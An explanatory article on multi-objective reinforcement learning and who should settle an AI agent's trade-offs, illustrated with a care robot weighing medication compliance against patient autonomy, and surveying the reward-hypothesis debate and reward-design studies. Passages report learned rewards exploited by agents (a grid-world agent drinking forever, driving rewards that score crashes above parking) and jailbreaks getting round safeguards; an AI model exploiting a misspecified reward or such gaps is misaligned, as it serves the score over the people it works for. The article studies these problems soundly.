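# Letting a human operator settle the trade-offs between an AI agent's objectives

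## Objectives, policies and the people who decide

An AI agent is software that takes actions to pursue aims people have set for it. Most agents in practical use have several conflicting aims. The lorry in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026), for example, has to be safe, fast and energy-efficient, and improving one of these often worsens another. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, a branch of AI research, an agent learns by trial and error and is scored separately on each aim. Separate scores let a person see how much a gain on one aim worsens the others and decide whether to accept the trade-off, but who should make that decision is an open question.

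The philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson programmed a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to remind patients to take their medicine. AZoRobotics reports that when a patient refuses a dose, the robot weighs the risk of missing it against respect for the patient's autonomy, and backs off if the risk is low, for example if the drug is a painkiller. In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) treat such conflicts between objectives as normal. They argue that the ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed for constraining AI differ widely, but all require decisions that consider several factors at once.

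Suppose a patient refuses an evening dose and a care robot has five options. Each option has a score from 0 to 1 for compliance (how well it serves the treatment) and another for autonomy (how well it respects the patient's decision). The scores are made up for illustration.

| Action | What the robot does | Compliance | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | Insists until the patient gives in | 1.0 | 0 |
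| a3 | Calls the nurse at once | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| a4 | Repeats the reminder every few minutes | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| a5 | Explains the risk and asks once more | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| a2 | Accepts the refusal and leaves | 0.5 | 1.0 |

One action dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. None of the five actions in the table dominates another, because compliance falls and autonomy rises with each row. Choosing among them therefore requires a view on patients' rights. Anyone could discard a sixth action scoring (0.5, 0.3), perhaps a rude reminder that makes the patient more resistant, without such a view, because a4 scores higher on both objectives.

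### From one reward to several

The standard model of an agent that acts step by step is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a transition function *T* that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function *R*, a distribution μ over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the care robot, a state might record the drug, the hours since the last dose and what the patient has just said. The transition function includes the chance that the patient takes the pill after a second reminder. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action.

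A policy, π, is a rule that gives the agent an action in each state, or a probability for each action. In the ordinary version of the model, the reward at each step is a single number, called a scalar reward. The value of a policy is its expected total discounted reward, so any two policies can be ranked. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, recall the classic result that when discounted rewards continue over an unlimited number of steps, there is always an optimal policy that takes the same action every time the agent is in a given state. If there are several optimal policies, they have the same value, so the reward gives no reason to prefer one over another after training.

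The multi-objective Markov decision process changes one part. The reward function now returns a vector reward, a list of *d* numbers with one for each objective, and the value of a policy becomes a list as well. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define this value vector as the discounted total of the reward vectors that the agent can expect to collect under the policy:

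$$\mathbf{V}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3 + \cdots\big],$$

where **r**₁ is the reward vector at the first step, **r**₂ the one at the second and so on, and 𝔼 is the average over everything that chance might do, the starting state included. The five pairs in the table are value vectors for a problem that lasts one step. Over a month the robot would need a fuller policy ("a3 for the antibiotic, a2 for the painkiller"), and the value vector would add up a month of compliance and a month of autonomy.

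The policies no longer have a clear order, because one can be higher on the first number and lower on the second. A utility function *u* restores the order by turning each value vector into one number for how much a person likes it. The simplest is the weighted sum, which multiplies each objective by a fixed positive weight and adds the results. With equal weights, a2 scores highest of the five actions, at 0.75. Another reasonable rule is to take the lower of the two numbers, which a nurse might prefer if she thinks neither a skipped treatment nor a bullied patient is tolerable. She would then choose a5, at 0.6, rather than a2.

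Roijers and colleagues allow that the utility function may never be written down, and may exist only in the user's mind and be revealed only by the choice the user makes. It may also be unavailable when the agent learns. In that case, *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, the agent may have to find a set of policies, each best under some version of the function.

### The Pareto front and the coverage set

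Even with no knowledge of *u*, a good deal of pruning is possible. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. A policy π drops out of it if some other allowed policy π′ meets two conditions:

$$V_i(\pi') \ge V_i(\pi) \text{ for every objective } i, \qquad V_j(\pi') > V_j(\pi) \text{ for at least one objective } j,$$

where the subscript picks out one objective's number from the value vector. All five of the robot's actions are on the front and the rude reminder is not. As long as more of an objective never makes the person worse off, throwing away what lies off the front costs nothing. (Usage varies a little. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) calls the policies the Pareto set and keeps "Pareto front" for their value vectors. Hayes and colleagues apply the word to the policies.)

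A coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best one for every utility function considered possible, so its size depends on which functions those are. If *u* could be any function that never falls when an objective improves, the set needs all five of the robot's actions. If *u* must be a weighted sum, a1 and a2 are enough. The other three lie below the straight line between those two, so no choice of weights ranks them first.

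Hayes and colleagues favour using such knowledge to shrink the set. They point out that the full front can be too large to compute and that much of it may be useless to the person choosing. This is reasonable when the knowledge is reliable, for instance when every objective is a quantity of goods with a market price. But assuming a weighted sum for the care robot removes a5 before the nurse sees any options, and she cannot know that it was there.

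A robot that tosses a coin each evening to choose between a1 and a2 averages (0.75, 0.5), which dominates a4 at (0.75, 0.4). Random mixing also beats a3 and a5. Hayes and colleagues explain that this is why a coverage set built for weighted sums is enough to construct a best policy for every non-linear utility function too, provided that random policies are acceptable and only averages matter. Roijers and colleagues give a medical example where averages are not what matters. A prescribing policy that gives one patient full relief with severe side effects, and the next patient neither, may look excellent across many patients, but each patient would have reason to complain.

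### Utility of averages, utility of single runs

The complaint rests on the difference between applying utility to average results and applying it to each run, which matters for everything an operator might later choose from. Suppose one option gives an even chance of (10, 0) or (0, 10), another gives (4, 4) for certain, and utility is the lower of the two numbers. The gamble averages (5, 5), which has a utility of 5. But every run of the gamble includes a 0, so its average utility across runs is 0. The certain option scores 4 either way, so someone would choose the gamble only if they applied utility to the averages.

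In the field's terms the first person maximises scalarised expected returns (SER) and the second maximises expected scalarised returns (ESR). With **G** for the total reward vector of one run, the two quantities are

$$\text{SER: } u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\big) \qquad\qquad \text{ESR: } \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big].$$

The utility of the average outcome and the average utility of the outcomes are equal when utility is a weighted sum. For other utility functions they can differ, and which one is right depends on how the results affect people. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter. If the employer is flexible about arrival times, early days make up for late ones and the average matters. If every late arrival brings a fine, each journey has to succeed on its own. The care robot is closer to the second case, because a patient it has bullied gets little comfort from its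 restraint the next day.

Optimising for single runs is also harder. Most learning algorithms split a total into the reward now and the value of what follows, but a non-linear utility of the total can't be split that way. The agent therefore has to track the reward it has already collected. For example, a robot that aims to give each patient a decent week must remember how often it has overridden that patient since Monday.

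A Pareto front computed on averages also causes trouble. The gamble's average of (5, 5) dominates (4, 4), so the front discards the certain option, which is the one a person with a single run would want. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) stated what a coverage set must satisfy under either criterion, but that condition alone doesn't give an algorithm a practical test for discarding a policy. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) proposed such a test, which compares whole distributions of outcomes. It builds on first-order stochastic dominance, under which one option beats another if it gives at least as good a chance of clearing every threshold and a better chance of clearing some. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) defined a larger set that contains the Pareto front and every policy that is optimal for a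 risk-averse person who cares about single runs. This set serves both that person and someone who cares about averages, but it has more policies to compute and look through.

Some harms take less time than a full run, so *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) adds a third option, applying utility at every step, and argues that one problem may need all three. Its example is a 30-day rota for three workers of unequal skill and three tasks of unequal toxicity. Less skilled workers receive a larger dose from the same task, and the utility functions penalise doses above roughly 25 a day or 400 a month. Optimising each month as a single run produced a rota that kept switching people and held all three near the monthly threshold, with some days over the daily one. Optimising the average month protected the two more skilled workers and left the least skilled with the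 excess. Applying utility at every step mostly kept people on the tasks that suited their skill. Multiplying all three utilities together put an even heavier load on the least skilled worker than optimising the average month did.

The experiment is a toy problem with three training runs per method, and Mertens and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. They interpret the sacrificed worker as a sign that the company needs more staff or better protection. But the workers, tasks and doses were the same throughout, and who got hurt depended on when the utility function was applied. A designer usually decides that before training, and it can look like a technical setting.

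### Designer, operator, stakeholder

A designer is the person or company that builds and trains the agent before anyone uses it. An operator runs the agent in use and is responsible for how it trades one objective against another. A stakeholder is anyone whom the agent's actions affect. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in a similarly broad sense. For the care robot, the designer is the manufacturer and the operator might be the nurse in charge of the ward. The stakeholders include the patient, the family and the people in the next beds, who wait while the robot argues. One person can be both operator and stakeholder, such as a patient who sets up the robot at home. On the ward, though, the patient whose autonomy is at stake does not control the robot.

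The EU's AI Act divides these roles differently. Its "operator" can be a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The ward nurse's side most closely matches the "deployer". Yesiltuna (2026) explains that this term was nearly new to EU law and means a person or body using an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A daughter who runs the robot for her father at home is therefore an operator in the ordinary sense but not the legal one. The designer corresponds roughly to the Act's "provider", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as a person or body that develops an AI system.

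### Learning, selection, execution

Work with a multi-objective agent has three stages. In the learning stage, an algorithm produces either one policy or a set of policies with their value vectors. In the selection stage, a person or a formula selects one policy from the set. In the execution stage, the agent follows that policy. If the utility function is known from the start, learning produces a single policy and there is no selection stage.

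Separating the stages helps when the trade-off is not settled at the time of learning. Roijers and colleagues imagine a public transport network whose planners weigh travel time against pollution, with the price of pollution credits changing daily. Replanning the network every morning may be infeasible, but planners can compute a set of policies once and look up the best one for the day's price. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also assumes that the preferred trade-off is usually unpredictable and can change over time. For example, a robot should move fast while energy is plentiful and carefully when it runs short. Instead of separate policies, the set can be a single preference-conditioned policy, a trained model that takes the desired trade-off as an input, so people select a behaviour by changing that input. The stages can also interleave,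 with the agent learning while it acts and people revising their choice as they watch.

Somebody's view of the trade-off has to enter at one of these stages, and there are five main answers to whose it should be and when:

1. The designer writes a single scalar reward before training, and the trade-off is whatever that reward implies.
2. The designer writes limits and priorities, such as a ceiling on missed doses that no gain in autonomy can buy off, and the agent optimises within them.
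3. The operator looks at policies that an algorithm has already computed, with their value vectors, and chooses one.
4. The system learns the operator's preferences, by asking questions or by observing reactions, and applies what it has learned.
5. A collective rule, such as a vote or a formula that gives extra weight to whoever fares worst, combines the interests of everyone affected.

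## The case for one reward fixed in advance, and its limits

A designer who writes a single scalar reward before training settles every trade-off in advance, so nobody has to revisit them while the agent works. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the "reward hypothesis", which holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. If he is right, a well-chosen reward can settle the care robot's conflict between compliance and autonomy.

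Sutton and his co-authors went further in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). They conjectured that perception, language, social skill and the other abilities of intelligence would emerge in an agent that learns to maximise reward in a rich enough environment. One of their main examples is AlphaZero, which learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had written separate objectives for openings, tactics and endgames, and had struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned to balance territory against influence and attack against defence without anyone telling it how to weigh them. Many apparent conflicts are like this, because the objectives are means to one end and an agent can find the best balance by practising. But Go players agree that the end is to win, whereas a patient's autonomy matters even when it does nothing for the treatment.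 Practice on the ward therefore cannot teach the robot how much compliance to give up for the sake of autonomy.

Silver and colleagues point out that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. People can also supply the reward themselves, through thumbs-up buttons or questionnaires, which suits goals they can recognise but can't define. Silver and colleagues treat multi-objective learning as a special case. They argue that a solution to a specialised problem rarely generalises, whereas a solution to the general problem also covers the special cases.

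### Five conditions for a single reward

When does the reward hypothesis hold? Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a person's preferences must be like. The preferences concern histories, meaning everything the agent observes and does, and lotteries between histories. Four of the conditions come from the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

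- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some odds of getting A rather than C are exactly as good as B.

A person who meets all four conditions ranks all lotteries by the average value of some utility function. The designer can easily turn that function into a reward by giving the agent, at each step, the amount by which the step raises the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but computing them may require a complete memory of the past.

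A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, and it needs a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same event in front of two histories must multiply the difference between them by a factor γ between 0 and 1 that depends only on the event. Utility then unrolls one step at a time:

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where *t* is the first step, *h* is the rest of the history and *r* is the reward. Last night may therefore shrink the difference between tonight's options but never reverse it. A nurse breaks the condition if she would accept a firm reminder tonight only on the understanding that the robot backed off last night.

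Bowling and colleagues give the example of a driverless taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. Given the theorem, anyone who doubts that one number can capture this balance has to name which of the theorem's conditions their preferences break.

Suppose a hospital wants as much compliance as possible while keeping average autonomy at 0.5 or above. It prefers a5, at (0.6, 0.7), to a3, at (0.9, 0.1), because a3 breaks the limit. Mixing each option equally with a2 gives averages of (0.55, 0.85) for a5 and (0.7, 0.55) for a3. Both mixtures meet the limit, and the one with a3 has more compliance, so the hospital's preference reverses, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained problems can fall outside their conditions. In this case, the axiom seems more reasonable than the hospital's preferences. Leaving other patients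 alone does not help the patients who get a3, and a limit applied to each patient would have ruled out a3 in both comparisons.

Completeness is harder to justify as a requirement. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject goals that are incomparable or incommensurable. But a nurse may have no settled view on whether a5 is better than a2, which is different from finding them equally good. A slight improvement to one would make her prefer it if she found them equally good, but may not if she has no settled view. A designer who assigns rewards to both anyway is making the comparison for her.

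Designers can also learn the reward from human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and an algorithm fits a reward model that gives the preferred ones higher scores. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a summary of a 2025 conference paper, the researcher Lukas writes that such techniques are still the go-to method for aligning the most advanced language models. He also calls them far from perfect, citing the discovery of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Judging examples is often easier than choosing weights, but the result is still one scalar reward, and the people who made the comparisons have set the trade-off in it.

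### No weight selects the middle options

The usual way to combine two objectives into one reward is a weighted sum. Compliance gets a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and autonomy gets the remaining 1 − *w*. Then a1 scores *w*, a2 scores 1 − *w*/2, and the two tie at *w* = 2/3.

| Action | (compliance, autonomy) | w = 0.5 | w = 2/3 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1, insist | (1.0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.8 |
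| a3, call the nurse | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.633 | 0.74 |
| a4, keep reminding | (0.75, 0.4) | 0.575 | 0.633 | 0.68 |
| a5, explain and ask again | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.65 | 0.633 | 0.62 |
| a2, accept and leave | (0.5, 1.0) | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.6 |

The middle options come closest to winning at a weight of 2/3, where leaving and insisting tie, but they still lose by about 0.033. Below 2/3 the robot always leaves, and above 2/3 it always insists. A designer who finds the robot too pushy and gradually lowers the weight will see no change until the robot starts leaving every time. The designer would not learn from these results that a gentler option existed.

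A short proof covers every weight, starting from the fair coin toss between a1 and a2, which dominates a4 on average. A coin that picks a1 85% of the time averages (0.925, 0.15) and dominates a3, and one that picks a1 25% of the time averages (0.625, 0.75) and dominates a5. With positive weights, a mixture that dominates an option also has a higher weighted sum. But the mixture's weighted sum is only an average of the scores of a1 and a2, so at least one of those two must score as high as the mixture, and therefore higher than the option in the middle. (At a weight of exactly 0 or 1 only one objective counts, and a2 or a1 wins outright.)

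A defender of weighted sums can use the same arithmetic to reply that nobody should want a4 if a coin toss between a1 and a2 gives as much compliance and more autonomy. This is a good reply for some problems. For example, a delivery company that cares about its monthly fuel and time has no reason to refuse a mixture of fast and slow routes that improves both totals.

With a fair coin, no patient on the ward gets the average scores. Half the patients who refuse a dose have an autonomy score of 0, and the other half get no explanation of the risk. Under a4, every patient scores 0.4. Also, at *w* = 2/3 the reward gives the fair coin the same score as insisting every time, so a trained agent has no reason to keep the coin fair. The designer would have to impose the mixture by some other means.

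A better defence is that a scalar reward need not be a weighted sum. The designer could set the reward to the lower of the two numbers, which is highest for a5, and an ordinary single-objective algorithm would then learn a5. For a decision that happens once, any utility function can be the reward. An argument against weighted sums is therefore not enough to rule out scalar rewards, and the literature does not always distinguish the two.

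### Utility that does not add up over time

The lower-number reward can teach the agent the wrong plan once there is a second evening. Suppose the nurse judges each patient's treatment by the lower of the two totals over both evenings. The best plan is a4 on one evening and a2 on the other, which totals (1.25, 1.4) and scores 1.25. Doing a5 twice totals (1.2, 1.4) and scores 1.2. But an agent rewarded with the lower number each evening gets 0.9 for the best plan (0.4 for a4 and 0.5 for a2) and 1.2 for doing a5 twice, so it learns the plan that the nurse ranks second.

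Adding minimums generally gives a different result from taking the minimum of the sums, and the same is true of most non-linear utilities. The best action also depends on what happened earlier. The nurse wants a2 after a4 but wants a5 again after a5, even though the patient may be in the same condition.

Defenders of a single reward can answer that the state should include the running totals, so that the designer can reward each increase in the lower one. On the first evening, a4 raises the lower total from 0 to 0.4, for a reward of 0.4. On the second, a2 raises it to 1.25, for a reward of 0.85. The rewards sum to 1.25, as the nurse wanted. This is a small example of the history-based reward of Bowling and colleagues.

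How much memory this takes depends on the utility function. Over 30 evenings the robot could follow about 9 × 10²⁰ different sequences of the five actions, but they lead to at most 46,376 different pairs of totals, so a utility function that depends only on the totals is manageable. The robot needs more memory if the order of events also matters, for example if two harsh evenings in a row are worse than two a week apart. For an arbitrary utility function, it has to remember the entire sequence.

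### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

Difficulties of this kind led Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, to ask which tasks a Markov reward, one without memory, can convey. They considered three ways a designer might define what she wants from a learning agent: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of particular runs. For each, they proved that some tasks have no matching Markov reward.

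One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. Transferred to the ward, the robot visits patients A and B in turn and has time to stay and talk with exactly one of them. Either will do. Let the reward be *s* for staying and *l* for leaving, with a subscript for the patient. Staying only with A earns *s*_A + *l*_B and staying only with B earns *l*_A + *s*_B. The unacceptable policies, staying with both or with neither, earn *s*_A + *s*_B and *l*_A + *l*_B. Whatever the four numbers are,

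$$(s_A + l_B) + (l_A + s_B) = (s_A + s_B) + (l_A + l_B).$$

The two acceptable policies together earn the same total reward as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than each of the unacceptable ones.

Memory also solves this problem, because if the state records whether the robot has already stayed with A, the reward for staying with B can depend on it. A vector reward would work too. The designer can count patients visited at length and patients left as separate objectives, and accept the policies that score at least one on each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proved that some vector reward can characterise any set of deterministic policies, but it gave no algorithm for checking when a given number of dimensions is enough.

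Such cases also arise outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no matching reward, and these failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They acknowledge that the trends may not hold in larger environments. They also found efficient algorithms that either produce a suitable reward or report that none exists.

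One of their theorems shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments and still have no single reward that works in all of them. So Alice needs to know precisely where Bob will work before she fixes his reward, and a robot manufacturer that sells to many hospitals usually doesn't know precisely where its robots will work.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved a broader result for multiple objectives. They define a task as a complete ranking of policies based on each policy's expected total for every objective. If any Markov reward reproduces that ranking, so does some weighted sum of the objectives. Therefore, no Markov reward can reproduce a ranking by the lowest objective, by strict priority or by thresholds, except in degenerate cases, such as when the same objective is lowest under every policy.

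To see why, suppose one action earns (1, 0) at every step, the other earns (0, 1), and the designer ranks policies by the lower of their two average rewards. Always taking the same action makes the lower average 0. Choosing between the actions by a fair coin toss at each step gives averages of (0.5, 0.5), so this policy should rank first. But under any scalar reward, its value is the midpoint of the other two policies' values, so it can't be higher than both.

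The theorem depends on what counts as expressing a task. Skalse and Abate note that if a task is a single policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward makes it optimal. They require the full ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training does find. That requirement is reasonable, but their rankings apply utility to average results. A nurse who applies utility to each patient's results separately has different preferences, and if those satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, a scalar reward with enough memory captures them exactly.

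### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

*Scalar reward is not enough*, by Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), responds directly to Silver and colleagues. Several of their arguments concern what a single number can represent. They point out that weighted sums miss solutions in the concave regions of the Pareto front, where a3, a4 and a5 lie. They also reverse the argument from generality. A scalar reward is a vector reward with one entry, so methods for vector rewards also cover scalar rewards, but not vice versa.

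Vamplew and colleagues also infer from biology that no single fixed reward lies behind natural intelligence. Animals have to respond to pain immediately but can put off hunger for hours or days, and the brain values food more when the animal is hungry. This seems to be their weakest evidence. A scalar reward can depend on the state, so a reward that is higher for food when the animal is hungry would produce the same pattern.

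Their argument about changing priorities is stronger. An agent that receives separate scores can follow one trade-off while learning what would be best under others, so it can switch to another almost at once. An agent that receives only the total has no record of how much of it came from each objective. If the hospital later decides to give autonomy more weight, the manufacturer has to write a new reward and train the agent again.

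Vamplew and colleagues consider the reply that an agent with a scalar reward might develop several internal objectives of its own, as evolution produced animals with hunger and thirst. They find this conceivable, but the agent would have to modify its own internal structure, and they think it is more practical for people to design the objectives directly.

On the multi-objective challenge, Bowling and colleagues grant that vector rewards can express more goals than scalar ones, but they point out that the additional goals always break at least one of the five conditions. This effectively answers someone who has coherent preferences and doubts that a number can represent them. It does not help someone who has yet to form those preferences, because Bowling and colleagues' algorithm for constructing a reward takes a complete preference relation as its input.

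It is often trivially true that some reward fits a choice a person has already made. Once the nurse has settled on a5, the designer can set the reward to 1 for a5 and 0 for anything else. Silver and colleagues make the same point when they note that a suitably chosen reward can, in principle, encode any behaviour. Vamplew and colleagues deny that a designer can therefore write the right reward before anyone has seen what the agent could do. They remark that describing a squirrel as a maximiser of "survival" does not tell an engineer how to build a reward that would make a machine behave like one.

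### How well designers write rewards

Experiments, unlike axioms, can help settle whether people are able to write good rewards in advance. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its aim is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. Participants set the reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They received $40, and those whose agents finished in the top ten received another $10.

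The rewards had to work wherever the food and water were. To test this, the researchers calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and compared its performance with that of the best policy for the real aim. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% passed, so 53% of participants had submitted a reward that failed to encode the task.

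The most common mistake was to rate how good each condition is and forget that rewards accumulate. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger. The participant therefore assigned 1.0 to neither, 0.3 to hungry only, −0.35 to thirsty only and −1.0 to both. Each number is plausible by itself, but together they make the best policy to stand by the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 step after step while hungry. Of the participants, 83% talked about ranking conditions this way, and only 30% mentioned accumulation.

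In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Booth and colleagues suspected that this fits the reward to one learning algorithm, so they retested every reward that participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one of the standard algorithms. One gave up a reward that scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm for one that scored 1,031. This measure is somewhat harsh, since participants were competing using an algorithm of their own choice and had no reason to care about the others. The 53% figure does not have this problem, but it comes from an hour's work on a single toy task. However, that task had an agreed aim and only four numbers to set, which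 is far simpler than weighing treatment against autonomy.

Published work on self-driving cars has similar faults. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, reviewed 19 papers and examined the rewards of ten in detail, often by writing to the researchers. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the reward for two simple trips, one where the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one where it stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher score to the trip that ended in a crash.

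They then asked how much risk each reward tolerates. Imagine a reward of 1 for arriving, −10 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. If *p* is the chance of arriving safely, driving is exactly as good as staying parked when

$$p \times 1 + (1-p)\times(-10) = 0,$$

which gives *p* = 10/11, or ten safe trips for every crash. With trips of 10 kilometres, and counting half a trip for the crash, the reward approves of driving as long as the car covers at least 105 kilometres per collision. A penalty of −10 may have looked severe to the person who wrote it.

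None of the nine real rewards required the car to drive more safely than a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest set a standard that a car could meet while crashing about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for such a driver. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards do not apply. The calculation also leaves out the discounting that nearly all the papers used in training, but neither point comes close to explaining a factor of 2,000.

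One possible defence of lenient penalties is that an untrained agent penalised heavily for every collision may learn that it is safest never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting training with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves, but someone still has to know that value. All eight research teams that described their design process had instead adjusted the reward until the car behaved acceptably. A designer who works this way is in effect choosing among policies, but only among those that training happened to produce, and without a record of each one's trade-offs.

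Designers can check some trade-offs before training. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes search agents that are scored from 0 to 1 on the accuracy of their answer and on their progress in finding relevant documents. The designers multiplied the progress score by 0.25 and added it to the accuracy score as a bonus. A perfect answer always outranks a worthless one, but when two answers are similar in quality, the one with the better search can score higher. The designers also applied several weights to 3,840 saved runs and counted how often the bonus reversed the order of two answers.

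This worked because the designers already knew which reversals would be errors. They value finding documents mainly because it leads to better answers. Knox and colleagues' test relied on a similar consensus, since hardly anyone would rather crash than stay parked. A manufacturer could use the same method to make sure the care robot never scores the rude reminder above a4. But it could not choose between a4 and a5 this way, because the method needs a correct answer to compare the reward with, and nurses, patients and families may disagree about what that is.

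## Limits and priority orders fixed by the designer

A manufacturer may not know how to weigh a patient's autonomy against compliance, yet still be certain that its robot should never wear a patient down until he gives in. It can score the two separately and write a rule for conflicts between them, such as a minimum autonomy score that applies however much compliance would improve. The manufacturer deliberately gives the operator no say in this rule. A night nurse with twelve patients and a list of missed doses has good reasons to want a robot that insists, but the patient would suffer for it.

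Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, also object to having a system learn such rules. A system that watches people picks up their habits, which may be unethical, and some norms must hold without exception. For instance, a robot sent to buy something should never decide to steal it.

### Thresholded lexicographic ordering

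A lexicographic order ranks the objectives and uses a lower-ranked one only to break ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. If autonomy comes first on the ward, the robot always leaves, regardless of compliance, because a2 has the highest autonomy and nothing ties with it.

Thresholds create ties on purpose. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, have the designer rank the objectives from 1 to *K* and give each one except the last a threshold τ, beyond which more of that objective counts for nothing. Comparing two policies then takes three steps:

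1. Cap every objective except the last at its threshold, replacing $V_i$ with $\min(V_i, \tau_i)$.
2. Compare the capped values on objective 1. If they differ, the policy with the higher value wins.
3. If they tie, go on to objective 2, and so on down to the last objective.

With autonomy first and a threshold of 0.4, the care robot's options look like this:

| Action | Autonomy | Capped at 0.4 | Compliance |
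|---|---|---|---|
| a1, insist | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| a3, call the nurse | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| a4, keep reminding | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| a5, explain and ask again | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| a2, accept and leave | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

With a threshold of 0.4, three actions tie, so compliance decides between them and a4 is selected. A threshold of 0 selects a1, 0.1 selects a3, 0.7 selects a5, and anything higher selects a2. A weighted sum can select only a1 or a2, whatever the weights. Tercan and Prabhu add that thresholds are easier to write when the objectives are in units that can't be converted into each other, such as money, time and carbon emissions.

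A designer can also set a limit relative to the best available result, called a slack. For example, a traveller might accept a journey up to 20% slower than the fastest possible one, instead of requiring arrival within 30 minutes. The two kinds of limit behave differently when few options are available. Suppose only a1 and a3 are possible one evening. Neither reaches the threshold of 0.4, so the rule picks a3 because 0.1 is better than 0. With a slack of 0.3, both actions are acceptable because 0 is within 0.3 of 0.1, and the robot then insists. A slack can therefore reduce the patient's protection even when the best available action offers little.

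### Constrained optimisation

Engineers often write a limit as a condition that the policy must meet:

$$\max_{\pi} V_{\text{comp}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{\text{aut}}(\pi) \ge 0.4.$$

A standard way to solve this puts a price λ on falling short of the limit, called a Lagrange multiplier:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_{\text{comp}}(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(V_{\text{aut}}(\pi) - 0.4\big).$$

The agent changes its policy to raise *L*. Meanwhile, the algorithm raises λ when autonomy is below 0.4 and lowers it, though never below zero, when autonomy is above 0.4.

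For any fixed weight on autonomy, however, *L* is a weighted sum, and no weighted sum ranks a4 first. The robot insists if the weight is below 0.5 and leaves if it is above. At exactly 0.5 the two actions tie, and the best policy that meets the limit is to insist with 60% of patients and leave the other 40% alone. This policy's average scores of (0.8, 0.4) beat a4's, but it gives most patients no autonomy.

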